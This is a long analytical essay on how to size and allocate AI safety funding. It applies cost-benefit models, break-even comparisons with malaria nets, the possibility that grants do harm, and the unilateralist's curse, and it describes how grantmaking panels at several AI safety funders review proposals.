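The ideal total has fallen from 100 to 60, but the field should still double its spending from 30 to 60. Only 2 of the extra 30 should go to misalignment, which is already close to its new ideal. If the total can't grow, the best split is 10 for misalignment, 12.5 for misuse and 7.5 for concentration of power, so misalignment work should lose almost half its money. A lower estimate for one pathway is therefore mainly a reason to redirect money, as long as the field is well below its ideal size.

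A tenfold cut like Garfinkel's would reduce the weight of misalignment to 6 and the ideal total to 46. The field should then grow by about half, while misalignment work should shrink by two-thirds. The Future Fund offered $500,000 for a smaller change, from 15 percent to 7, which would roughly halve the ideal budget for preventing loss of control. Whether the fund should then have spent less would depend on whether it was already spending more than that reduced budget.

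### What governments would pay

To decide how much to spend on saving lives, governments estimate how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, and use this to calculate the value of a statistical life. If people will pay $1,000 each to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the value is $10 million.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the method to a US programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for one from engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply about a 1.85 percent risk in the next decade of an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The average American would therefore have about a 1 percent chance of dying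 in such an event, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of such an event by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, which is still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans alive today, so the case doesn't depend on future generations.

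On these cautious assumptions, the programme would fail the cost-benefit test if its estimated benefit were cut by about 40 percent. But Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction. The benefits are then over 20 times the costs, at $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, and the programme would pass even after a tenfold cut. The main weakness is that they give no detailed calculation for the 0.1 or 0.5 points. They ask readers to imagine a thousand versions of our world and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They also don't divide the benefit among the three dangers, and AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost.

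Passing this test doesn't mean that a philanthropist should pay. Cutting the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, so spending $400 billion to do it would cost $80,000 per life. A cut of 0.5 points would lower that to $16,000, still about three times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. Within the programme, spending $10 billion on AI would match the cost per life of nets only if it reduced the risk by about 0.036 points, or roughly 3.5 percent of the AI risk that Ord's figure implies for the decade.

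### Jones's model of the ideal total

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, tries to calculate how much of its income the United States should spend on AI risk. In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. Spending is at its best level when giving up another dollar of consumption costs as much well-being as the better chance of survival adds. This gives

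**s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v**

Here s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, and δ is the risk that remains. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If that life is valued at $10 million and a year's consumption is $56,000, v is about 180. If η is 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, the right side is 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8 percent of its income.

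Since the effectiveness of spending changes as spending grows, Jones also needs a curve that links the two:

**risk = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φe^(−αx))**

With no spending (x = 0), the risk is δ₀. The country's spending can remove at most a fraction φ of that risk, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. The main case assumes that δ₀ is 1 percent, that half of it is removable, and that spending an entire year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent. It also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years, and it gives no weight to future generations.

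| Assumptions | Optimal spending each year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case, 1% risk | 15.8% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% |
| 0.1% risk | 0 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Each life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| A future generation as large as the present one also counts | 29.5% |

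Halving the risk roughly halves the optimal spending, but a tenfold cut reduces it to zero. This happens because the first dollar has a limited value on Jones's curve, and if that is less than the value of consuming it, the country should spend nothing. With logarithmic returns, the first dollar is always worth spending, so the optimal spending never falls to zero.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations. It was zero in 33 percent of them, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. When Jones allowed the risk to be as high as 10 percent, optimal spending was zero in only 13 percent of the simulations. These shares depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't the probability that spending would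 be a mistake.

The results are hard to reconcile with the model's numbers. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per American. This reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to count the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. Counting the lost consumption in all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP is then optimal at a 10 percent risk, and 8.3 percent is optimal at a 5 percent risk. At a 1 percent risk the optimum is zero, and most of the simulations in the 0 to 2 percent range would also give zero.

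Jones's broader claim, made in slides from August 2025, is easier to defend. He says it is straightforward to justify spending $100 billion a year, about a third of one percent of GDP. Over ten years that is $1 trillion, or about $3,000 per American, which is worth paying to reduce a person's risk of death by 0.03 percentage points. The spending is therefore justified if it lowers a 1 percent risk to 0.97 percent. Jones's curve implies that it would achieve less than half of that reduction, but the curve is a guess, and the first trillion dollars might well do more good per dollar than spending a whole year's GDP would. The claim is also easier to accept if the risk is 5 percent, the median he cites from a survey of AI researchers.

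### What the money would buy

Two economists who discussed Jones's work agreed that the question is important but doubted that it has such a neat answer. One of them, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called the paper "admirably bold" but questioned its comparison of AI with Covid-19, when Americans in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he points out that the deaths and costs were clear in the pandemic, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the country would be buying. He also compares AI with climate change, where the trends are more predictable and the United States spends an estimated 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP.

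Jones's most useful question is whether spending on safety can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development, and by his figures AI investment was only about 1 percent of US GDP. A country willing to spend 8 or 16 percent of GDP on safety might do better to invest less in AI. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*, where he says that slowing AI dramatically is the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence, and that people won't do it because AI is too valuable. That overlooks alignment research and AI control, which may reduce the risk without slowing AI. But if Gans is mostly right, the main sacrifice for safety is the lost benefit of AI, which Jones's spending model leaves out.

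Lashkari also asks whether the death of everyone is only as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, and whether a society that can't agree on the probability should prepare for the highest plausible one. If it did, a lower best estimate would matter much less, because spending would depend on the highest estimate it still took seriously. He adds that people will learn more about the danger as they develop AI. A fixed ten-year plan leaves out the value of being able to change course.

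Judith Chevalier (2025) thinks Jones's main conclusion "seems incontrovertible" but doubts that governments will act on it. In *Existential AI risk*, she estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion to reduce the ten-year chance of a devastating asteroid strike by about 12 in a million. This implies a value of only about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones suggests. Each country has an incentive to leave the cost to others, since preventing extinction protects everybody. With AI, a country could even profit by pressing ahead while others hold back.

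### Why the ideal total doesn't value a grant

Jones calculates how much a country should spend, assuming the money works as modeled. A donor needs to know what a particular grant would do and judge that by a different standard. Jones and a donor can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same risk estimate.

A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) noted that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life that Jones uses. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was trying to persuade policymakers, who use the higher figure and count only their own citizens. A donor who counts everyone has more lives at stake, which closes part of the gap. If a project reduces the probability of human extinction by one in a million, the US government should be willing to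 pay $3.4 billion for it, at $10 million for each of 340 million Americans. A donor who can save a life anywhere for $5,500 should pay at most $44 million, about 77 times less.

Another commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* suspected that the summary left out how much risk reduction each dollar buys. Jones includes this as an assumption about the whole economy. At the start of his main curve, $10 million removes about one part in 8 million of the risk. The $10 million grant in the earlier example removes 80 times as much. If Jones's assumption described a real AI safety grant, the grant would cost over $10,000 per life saved even if catastrophe were certain, and a donor should buy bed nets instead. So anyone who uses Jones's model to argue for a particular grant has to show that the grant is much more effective than the model assumes.

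### When a smaller change is enough

A grant that starts close to break-even can fail after much less than a tenfold cut in the risk estimate. The $10 million grant breaks even at a probability of 2.3 percent, so a donor whose estimate falls from 3 percent to 2 percent should switch to nets. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median expert's estimate was above break-even, at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster's was below it, at 0.38 percent. A donor who averages the two gets 1.7 percent and should refuse the grant. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure could still fund AI safety, but only grants that remove at least six times as much of the risk as this one.

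A well-run funder keeps making grants until it reaches its bar for funding, so some of its grants will always be near that bar. GiveWell's average grant in 2025 was only twice as good as the weakest it would generally consider, so a tenfold cut in the value of all its grants would rule out the average one. If AI safety funders are also funding everything above their bar, any fall in the risk estimate should cost some grantees their money. The first tenfold fall in the estimate is harmless only if many grants are far above the bar, or if good projects are going unfunded. Muehlhauser's complaint that a shortage of grantmakers leaves millions of dollars unspent suggests that some good projects are going unfunded.

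Decisions about measures that impose large losses on society are also more sensitive to the risk estimate. Suppose that pausing AI for a year would remove a tenth of the risk to everyone alive. If the risk is 50 percent, the pause saves 400 million lives in expectation, and if it is 5 percent, 40 million. If superintelligence would have prevented every death during that year, as the strongest opponents of delay hope, the pause leads to about 62 million deaths. It is then worthwhile only if the risk is above 7.8 percent, so the first tenfold cut, from 50 to 5 percent, reverses the decision. If superintelligence would have prevented only a tenth of those deaths, the threshold is 0.8 percent, and the first cut does not change the decision.

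The same is true of deciding whether to develop AI at all. For an AI that speeds up growth but carries a single risk of extinction at the start, Jones's slides give a highest acceptable risk of 33 percent if each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, and 2 percent or lower if the value of extra consumption falls faster than that. Someone who lowers their risk estimate from 50 to 5 percent should switch from stopping AI to building it under the first assumption, but should still stop it under the second. Results like these can also depend on technical details. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code for his extension of *The AI Dilemma*, and the new version finds that some pause is best in cases where the old version did not.

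Shulman and Thornley point out that donors who care greatly about all future generations could justify almost any sacrifice for a small reduction in risk. A government with their values might pay researchers to abandon slightly dangerous technologies, or build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. For these donors, even the second tenfold cut in the risk estimate might not count against a pause. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject such policies, and that longtermists should ask governments only for measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

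### When lower risk makes the work more valuable

All these calculations assume that a project removes the same fraction of the risk however large the risk is, which is a poor assumption when catastrophe is almost certain. If a bridge is 100 metres too short, adding one metre won't help anyone cross. But if the bridge is probably about the right length and nobody knows exactly how wide the gap is, an extra metre might be enough to reach the other side.

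AI safety may be similar. Suppose humanity survives only if its safety work is good enough when powerful AI arrives, and nobody knows how good that is. The chance of survival then follows an S-shaped curve as the work improves. It rises slowly while success is very unlikely, quickly in the middle, and slowly again when success is almost assured. A simple version is

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−q))**

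where q measures the quality of the work relative to the difficulty of the problem. On this curve, an equal improvement in q always multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. The table shows what happens when a programme doubles the odds.

| Risk before | Risk after | Reduction in percentage points | Fraction of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 | 1% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 | 33% |
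| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 | 49% |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.25 | 50% |

Someone whose estimate of the risk falls from 99 percent to 50 percent should value the programme about 17 times as much as before. Even at 5 percent, the programme is worth more than at 99 percent. Below about 5 percent, it removes close to half of the risk, so its value falls in proportion to the probability, as in the calculations for the $10 million grant.

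This matters most for people as pessimistic as MIRI's leaders. If they came to think catastrophe was only about 50 percent likely, they would have reason to put more money into research, though their case for an international halt might weaken. For donors who already put the risk at 20 percent or less, any further drop in the estimate makes the work less valuable.

*How hard a problem is alignment?* gives a lower estimate of the risk but still calls for more work. Its author has become less worried over the past five years, mainly because of how language models turned out and progress in aligning them. But the author guesses that the field has done only 10 to 20 percent of the work and expects it to run out of time, so the author wants the field's growth rate to more than double. It is reasonable to hold both views if the problem is hard but no longer hopeless.

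The curve is only an illustration. Safety work might instead reduce many small, separate risks, and then each improvement would help whether or not the others succeed. Even when catastrophe is almost certain, some other kind of work might change q much more than research does, so a pessimist who gives up on one kind of work still has to consider the others.

### What the growth of 2026 changes

Jones told Gilson (2026) in January that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". In October 2025, Impatient_Longtermist compared global AI safety spending of just over $100 million in 2024 with 1 to 8 percent of US GDP, and concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. The $100 million figure was too low, because Coefficient Giving alone reported $168 million that year. That recommended amount is about 160 to 800 times the $1.85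 billion that funders expect to spend in 2026.

That gap is still enormous, but the top of the range depends on Jones's calculation for a risk of around 1 percent, where counting the full cost gives an optimum of zero. Shulman and Thornley's programme suggests a much smaller gap. It includes at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance over ten years, or $1 billion a year on average, and funders now expect to spend almost twice that annually. The $10 billion was a rough cost for one set of measures, not an estimate of the ideal total. Even so, we can no longer assume that every serious calculation would make the field's spending look tiny.

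A donor needs to know how far the growth has lowered the value of the next dollar. Suppose the $10 million grant was typical of what the next dollar could buy in 2025, when the funders in Manifund's tally spent about $570 million. The table shows how a $1.85 billion budget would change the grant's break-even probability against nets.

| How returns diminish | Value of the next dollar compared with 2025 | Break-even probability |
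|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all at this scale, as on Jones's curve | 100% | 2.3% |
| With the square root of yearly spending | 55% | 4.1% |
| With the logarithm of all spending to date, if $2 billion came before 2026 | 52% | 4.4% |
| With the logarithm of yearly spending | 31% | 7.4% |

A donor who puts the risk at 50 percent should make the grant in every row. A donor at 5 percent should make it in the first three rows but not the last, and a donor at 0.5 percent should refuse it in every row.

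The middle rows seem the most plausible. Cotton-Barratt cites a study that found that the number of leading contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors in new fields, and with its logarithm in mature ones. AI safety is still fairly new. Research from earlier years remains partly useful, so the stock of past work matters as well as this year's budget. But some findings about old models go out of date quickly, which makes yearly spending more important.

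In the three-pathway example, a field that spends 30 and then grows as fast as AI safety funders expect would spend about 98. That is close to the ideal total of 100 at the original weights, but well above the ideal of 60 for a funder who has cut the weight of misalignment to 20. If the field kept its old proportions, it would spend about 59 on misalignment, nearly three times the new ideal, and about the right amount on each of misuse and concentration of power. A funder with the lower estimate should cut misalignment work after this growth, whereas before it they should have expanded all three. But if MacAskill is right about how little money goes to work on concentration of power, the real field is much more lopsided than this example, and some of the money taken from misalignment should go to that work.

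## What a budget should do when the work may be harmful

The $10 million grant in the earlier examples always did some good. Suppose instead that it helps with probability q and otherwise does equal harm, adding to the risk of catastrophe as much as it was supposed to remove. Then

**expected value = value if it helps × (2q − 1)**

The multiplier is 0.8 if the donor is 90 percent confident that the grant helps, 0.2 at 60 percent and zero at 50 percent. At 40 percent it is −0.2, so on average the grant causes more deaths than it prevents.

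| Chance the grant helps | Lives saved if the risk is 50% | Cost per life | Lives saved if the risk is 5% | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40,000 | $250 | 4,000 | $2,500 |
| 90% | 32,000 | $313 | 3,200 | $3,125 |
| 60% | 8,000 | $1,250 | 800 | $12,500 |
| 50% | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 40% | −8,000 | – | −800 | – |

Malaria nets save a life for about $5,500. A donor who puts the risk at 5 percent and is sure the grant helps should prefer the grant to nets, and so should one who puts the risk at 50 percent and is only 60 percent sure the grant helps. But a donor who puts the risk at 5 percent and is only 60 percent sure should buy nets. Neither doubt seems enough by itself to favor nets, so a donor who considers them one at a time can easily miss this.

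If the risk is 5 percent, the donor has to be at least 73 percent confident that the grant helps before preferring it to nets, but if the risk is 50 percent, 52 percent confidence is enough. Some insiders' stated odds fall between these two confidence levels, including the very tentative estimate of a 60 percent chance that the field has done more good than harm so far. But that estimate covers the whole field, and a donor may have good reason to be more confident about a particular grant.

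Going from certainty that the work helps to 60 percent confidence cuts the grant's expected value to a fifth, as does lowering the risk estimate from 5 to 1 percent. While the expected value stays above zero, doubt about whether the work helps or harms has the same effect as any other reason to think the benefit is smaller than claimed. The two kinds of doubt differ once the value falls below zero, because a funder with more money can lower its bar and pay for work that does only a little good, but it should still spend nothing on work that does harm on average.

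### When the possible harm is larger or smaller than the benefit

If the grant does b units of good when it helps and h units of harm when it backfires, its expected value is zero when

**q = h ÷ (b + h)**

To be worth choosing over nets, the grant also has to make up for the roughly 1,800 lives that $10 million of nets would have saved. The table shows how confident the donor needs to be.

| Harm if the grant backfires | For the value to be above zero | To beat nets at 5% risk | To beat nets at 50% risk |
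|---|---|---|---|
| Half the benefit | 33% | 64% | 36% |
| Equal to the benefit | 50% | 73% | 52% |
| Twice the benefit | 67% | 82% | 68% |

A donor who thinks causing a death is twice as bad as failing to prevent one should use the bottom row even if the possible harm and benefit are equal. At a 5 percent risk, a project whose possible harm is a quarter of its possible benefit narrowly beats nets even if its chance of helping is 60 percent.

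Spending can also do good at first and then become harmful as it grows. Leicht warns that a flood of money through a few AI safety advocacy groups in Washington would provoke opponents, but the first few million dollars could still do good. In that case, the funder should stop when further grants no longer meet its bar, well before more money would do harm.

### A higher risk estimate can count against the work

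If a grant has only a 40 percent chance of helping, the expected loss is 80 lives at a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe, 800 at 5 percent and 8,000 at 50 percent. Someone who thinks alignment research mostly speeds up dangerous AI should oppose it more strongly if they raise their estimate of the danger. Telling these critics that catastrophe is more likely than they thought is therefore a poor way to persuade them to fund the research.

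This is only true if the harm is itself a higher chance of catastrophe. A higher risk estimate can win over a critic who objects to delay. Suppose a policy saves 4,000 lives if the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent, but delays new medicines, which causes 6,000 deaths. The policy does net harm. If the risk is 50 percent, it saves 40,000 lives and the delay still causes 6,000 deaths, so the policy is well worth having.

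The effect of a higher risk estimate also depends on why the donor raised it. If the donor is more worried because AI companies have turned out to be careless, the donor should also think those companies more likely to use safety research as an excuse to release a risky system. The grant is then less likely to help, which may partly cancel the effect of the higher risk.

### Moving money between pathways

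Suppose the funder in the earlier three-pathway budget now doubts whether misalignment work helps, and thinks it would otherwise do equal harm.

| Chance misalignment work helps | Ideal for misalignment | Ideal for misuse | Ideal for concentration of power | Ideal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |
| 90% | 48 | 25 | 15 | 88 |
| 60% | 12 | 25 | 15 | 52 |
| 50% or less | 0 | 25 | 15 | 40 |

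If misalignment work is harmful, the size of the field determines whether its money should be redirected within AI safety or withdrawn. The field in that example was spending 30, including 18 on misalignment. All 18 should move to the other two pathways, which could absorb it and another 10, so no money has to leave AI safety. If the field has already grown to 98, as in the later version of the example, the other pathways can use only 40 in total, and the remaining 58 should go to other causes.

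Doubt about every kind of work, by contrast, can justify cutting funding across the whole field. If work in each pathway has a 60 percent chance of helping and a 40 percent chance of doing equal harm, the ideal total falls to 20, so a field that spends 30 should shrink by a third and keep its proportions. If the chance of helping is 50 percent, the field should receive nothing. Harm in only some pathways can't by itself justify ending all funding, because harmless work remains to fund.

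### Screening out harmful grants

A funder that can recognise harmful proposals doesn't need to stop funding the area of work they come from. According to *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund tries to screen out grants with "a sufficiently high probability of large downside risks", and worries most about work that speeds up AI considerably or makes dangerous AI look safe. One grantmaker investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Others may then add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3.

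Negative scores let a grantmaker record that they think a project is harmful rather than just useless. If one grantmaker gives −5, it takes at least five scores of +4 to bring the average up to 2.5. But the scale stops at −5, so a project that might cause a disaster can score the same as one that would do moderate harm. The fund's separate rule about large downside risks is meant to catch the potential disasters.

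In *select examples of adverse selection in longtermist*, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund describes some anonymised applications that a central funder turned down. One had many buzzwords and endorsements, but the grantmakers couldn't see how the work differed from ordinary research to make AI more capable. Another came from someone whose professional competence worried a different funder, in a field where mistakes could do serious harm. Other applications raised problems such as credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. But the fund rejected most projects because it didn't expect the results to justify the cost.

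Caution also has drawbacks. The grantmaker began investigating minor concerns about one applicant, then found that another funder had already paid, apparently without making the same checks. As far as the grantmaker could later tell, none of the concerns came true.

A commenter from Manifund gave a numerical example of when screening is worthwhile. In the first case, out of 100 projects, one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing, so funding them all does 600 units of net good. In the second case, two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, so funding them all does 1,000 units of net harm. A screen that stops three-quarters of the harmful projects but also a quarter of the good ones would raise the expected total in the first case only from 600 to 650, and a slightly less accurate screen would lower it. In the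 second case, the same screen would raise the total from −1,000 to +750.

The commenter suspected that AI safety is more like the first case, in which the best projects do far more good than the worst do harm, and often don't look impressive at the start. This is plausible for small research grants, but less so for political campaigns or new AI companies, where the worst could do as much harm as the best do good.

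### When somebody else will pay

One funder's restraint may achieve little if others can fund the same project. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this is a problem even when everyone wants to do good. Each funder's estimate of a project's value will be somewhat wrong. If any one funder can make the project happen, the decision depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is usually too high.

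Suppose a project does 1 unit of harm and each funder's estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A single funder has a 16 percent chance of mistakenly thinking the project does good. With four independent funders, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50 percent. With thirteen funders, the number in Manifund's tally, the chance is 89 percent.

Real funders share donors and advisers and read the same arguments, so they aren't independent, and the true figure is probably lower. But this also makes their agreement less reassuring, because they may all have made the same mistake.

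Bostrom and colleagues propose that funders allow for this by raising their standards. In a version of the model where projects are as likely to be good as bad, a lone funder should support any project whose value it estimates to be above zero. With two funders, each should require an estimate above 0.54 units, and with four, about 1 unit. The funders don't have to talk to each other to do this, but each needs a rough idea of how many others could fund the project.

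A funder that refuses a harmful grant can prevent more deaths by also explaining its concerns to other funders. Suppose it refuses the $10 million grant because it expects the work to cause 800 deaths. If there is a 75 percent chance that somebody else will pay, refusing prevents only 200 deaths in expectation. If explaining its concerns reduces that chance to 25 percent, the funder prevents 600. The likelihood that others will pay is still a poor reason to fund the work, because the funder could save about 1,800 lives by spending the same money on nets.

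Funders often have good reasons to keep their concerns private. The Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker explains that a public rejection might reveal confidential information, discourage good applicants, or lead other funders to copy a subjective judgement. But silence can mislead donors. Several told another manager at the fund that they had supported projects because they were confident the fund would support them and they could pay sooner, when the fund had already rejected some of those projects.

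*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite view, and notes that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. A funder willing to act alone can support good work that others have missed. Members of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's team, then working through the Long-Term Future Fund, were the first to fund Robert Miles's AI safety videos, when other funders were sceptical of that kind of public communication. They now consider the grant one of their better ones.

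Giving every reviewer a veto would therefore create the opposite problem. If a project does 1 unit of good and any of nine reviewers can block it, the same random errors will stop it 79 percent of the time. A majority vote would wrongly reject it less than 1 percent of the time. That figure also assumes independent errors, and a majority could still reject an unusual project that only one reviewer understands.

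### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's panel

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which organises SFF's grant rounds, can refuse to help with a grant. It says it is most likely to refuse when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. SFC set up its advisory panel in 2026 to get opinions on disputed proposals, especially from organisations working in the same area.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), nine organisations took part. Four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFC asked the members to give a positive opinion, give a negative opinion or abstain on each of the 30 to 35 proposals, and to add any comments. It then used their answers to help decide which grants to object to.

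The panel cannot make or block a grant. SFC had first told the people evaluating proposals that the panel voted and could veto grants, and later blamed this on internal confusion about the panel's role. Manifund quotes SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, as saying that the 2026 process caused "backlash from some Evaluators" and delays, and that SFC did not go ahead with some applications that evaluators had recommended.

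An advisory role makes sense for the panel, since giving each of its nine members a veto would stop too many good projects. But the members are not neutral. SFC chose them from organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding, and some compete with applicants for the same money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the previous year's recommendations, including $919,000 for FAR.AI, $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation and $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety. These organisations' opinions are useful because they know the field well, but they may also have reasons to prefer their own approach.

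SFC usually tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and how many negative, but shows individual answers only to its staff and the fund's donors. Panel members can therefore criticise a proposal without starting a public quarrel, but outsiders can't check whether members were harder on competitors. SFC expects to use the panel more if AI causes more disruption, because it would then expect more grants to carry serious risks.

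The fund has also tried restricting whole categories of work. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of the 2026 evaluators complains about new eligibility policies, some of which aimed to keep "advocacy" projects from receiving a large share of the money. The evaluator thought these policies wasted time, left applicants uncertain and risked excluding good projects. A rule like this is easier to apply than a judgement about each proposal, but it treats careful and reckless campaigns the same.

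Opinions about harm are especially useful to SFF because its process lets a few enthusiastic evaluators direct a lot of money. Each evaluator specifies how valuable different amounts of funding would be for each applicant, and donors decide how much to rely on each evaluator. In 2025 the fund recommended $1.607 million for MIRI, of which $1.561 million came from a track with three evaluators. A simulated evaluator that averaged everyone's valuations recommended nothing for MIRI. The other evaluators may have preferred other projects, so this result doesn't show that they thought MIRI was harmful.

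Lightcone Commons, which uses a similar process, shows donors almost all of its evaluations before they commit money. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. An evaluator can recommend any organisation without the others' agreement. A donor can therefore learn that others think a project is harmful and still pay for it alone.

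### Paying in stages

A donor who can't tell in advance whether a project is harmful may be able to start small. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent and the $10 million grant has a 60 percent chance of helping. The donor first pays $1 million, which does a tenth of the possible good or harm and reveals which it is. If the work helps, the donor pays the other $9 million, and otherwise stops. The expected result is

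**0.6 × 4,000 − 0.4 × 400 = 2,240 lives saved**

The plan's expected cost is $6.4 million, or less than $2,900 per life, compared with $12,500 if the donor pays everything at once. If the first stage gives the right answer only 80 percent of the time, the cost rises to about $4,000 per life. The plan still costs less per life than nets if the first stage is right at least about two-thirds of the time.

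Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations, offers funding in similar steps. Pre-seed funding is $200,000 to $2 million, seed funding is $2 million to $20 million, and funding to expand can exceed $200 million. These steps could limit harm if the funder checks for it before each increase. If the funder checks only whether an organisation has met its targets, it may expand a project that makes AI more dangerous.

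Funding work in stages doesn't help when the first stage does most of the damage or the damage appears late. By the time ChatGPT led critics to conclude that RLHF had been harmful, nobody could withdraw the technique. Small grants can also prevent good work because, as the SFF evaluator points out, many projects need at least a year's funding before they can start or expand.

### Paying to find out

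Sometimes the best use of the money is to study whether the work helps. In the same example, a donor who can't learn more should buy nets and save about 1,800 lives. A study that could settle the question would have a 60 percent chance of showing that the grant helps, in which case the donor could save 4,000 lives instead. The study would save about 1,300 more lives in expectation, so it would be worth up to $7.2 million, almost as much as the grant itself. It would be worth much more if its answer applied to a whole branch.

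A donor who puts the risk at 0.5 percent should pay nothing for this study. Even if the grant were certain to help, it would cost $25,000 per life saved, so the donor would still choose nets. Research into whether safety work backfires is most valuable to people who think the danger is serious but are unsure what to do about it.

No study will settle the whole question, but some can test one way the work might backfire. Tice and colleagues did this by training models on stories about badly behaved AI. Researchers could also follow a sample of safety papers to see how often companies use them to make products more capable, or ask companies which safety results led them to release a model sooner. Staff may not answer honestly, and may not know what they would have done without the research.

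A donor may be unable to give a single probability that a grant helps, as DiGiovanni describes, but a range can still be enough to decide. If a donor who counts only people alive today puts the chance between 40 and 70 percent, the $10 million grant saves between −800 and 1,600 lives at a 5 percent risk. Nets would save more lives than even the top of that range, so the donor should refuse. At a 50 percent risk, the range is −8,000 to 16,000 lives. A study showing at least a 53 percent chance of helping would then justify the grant.
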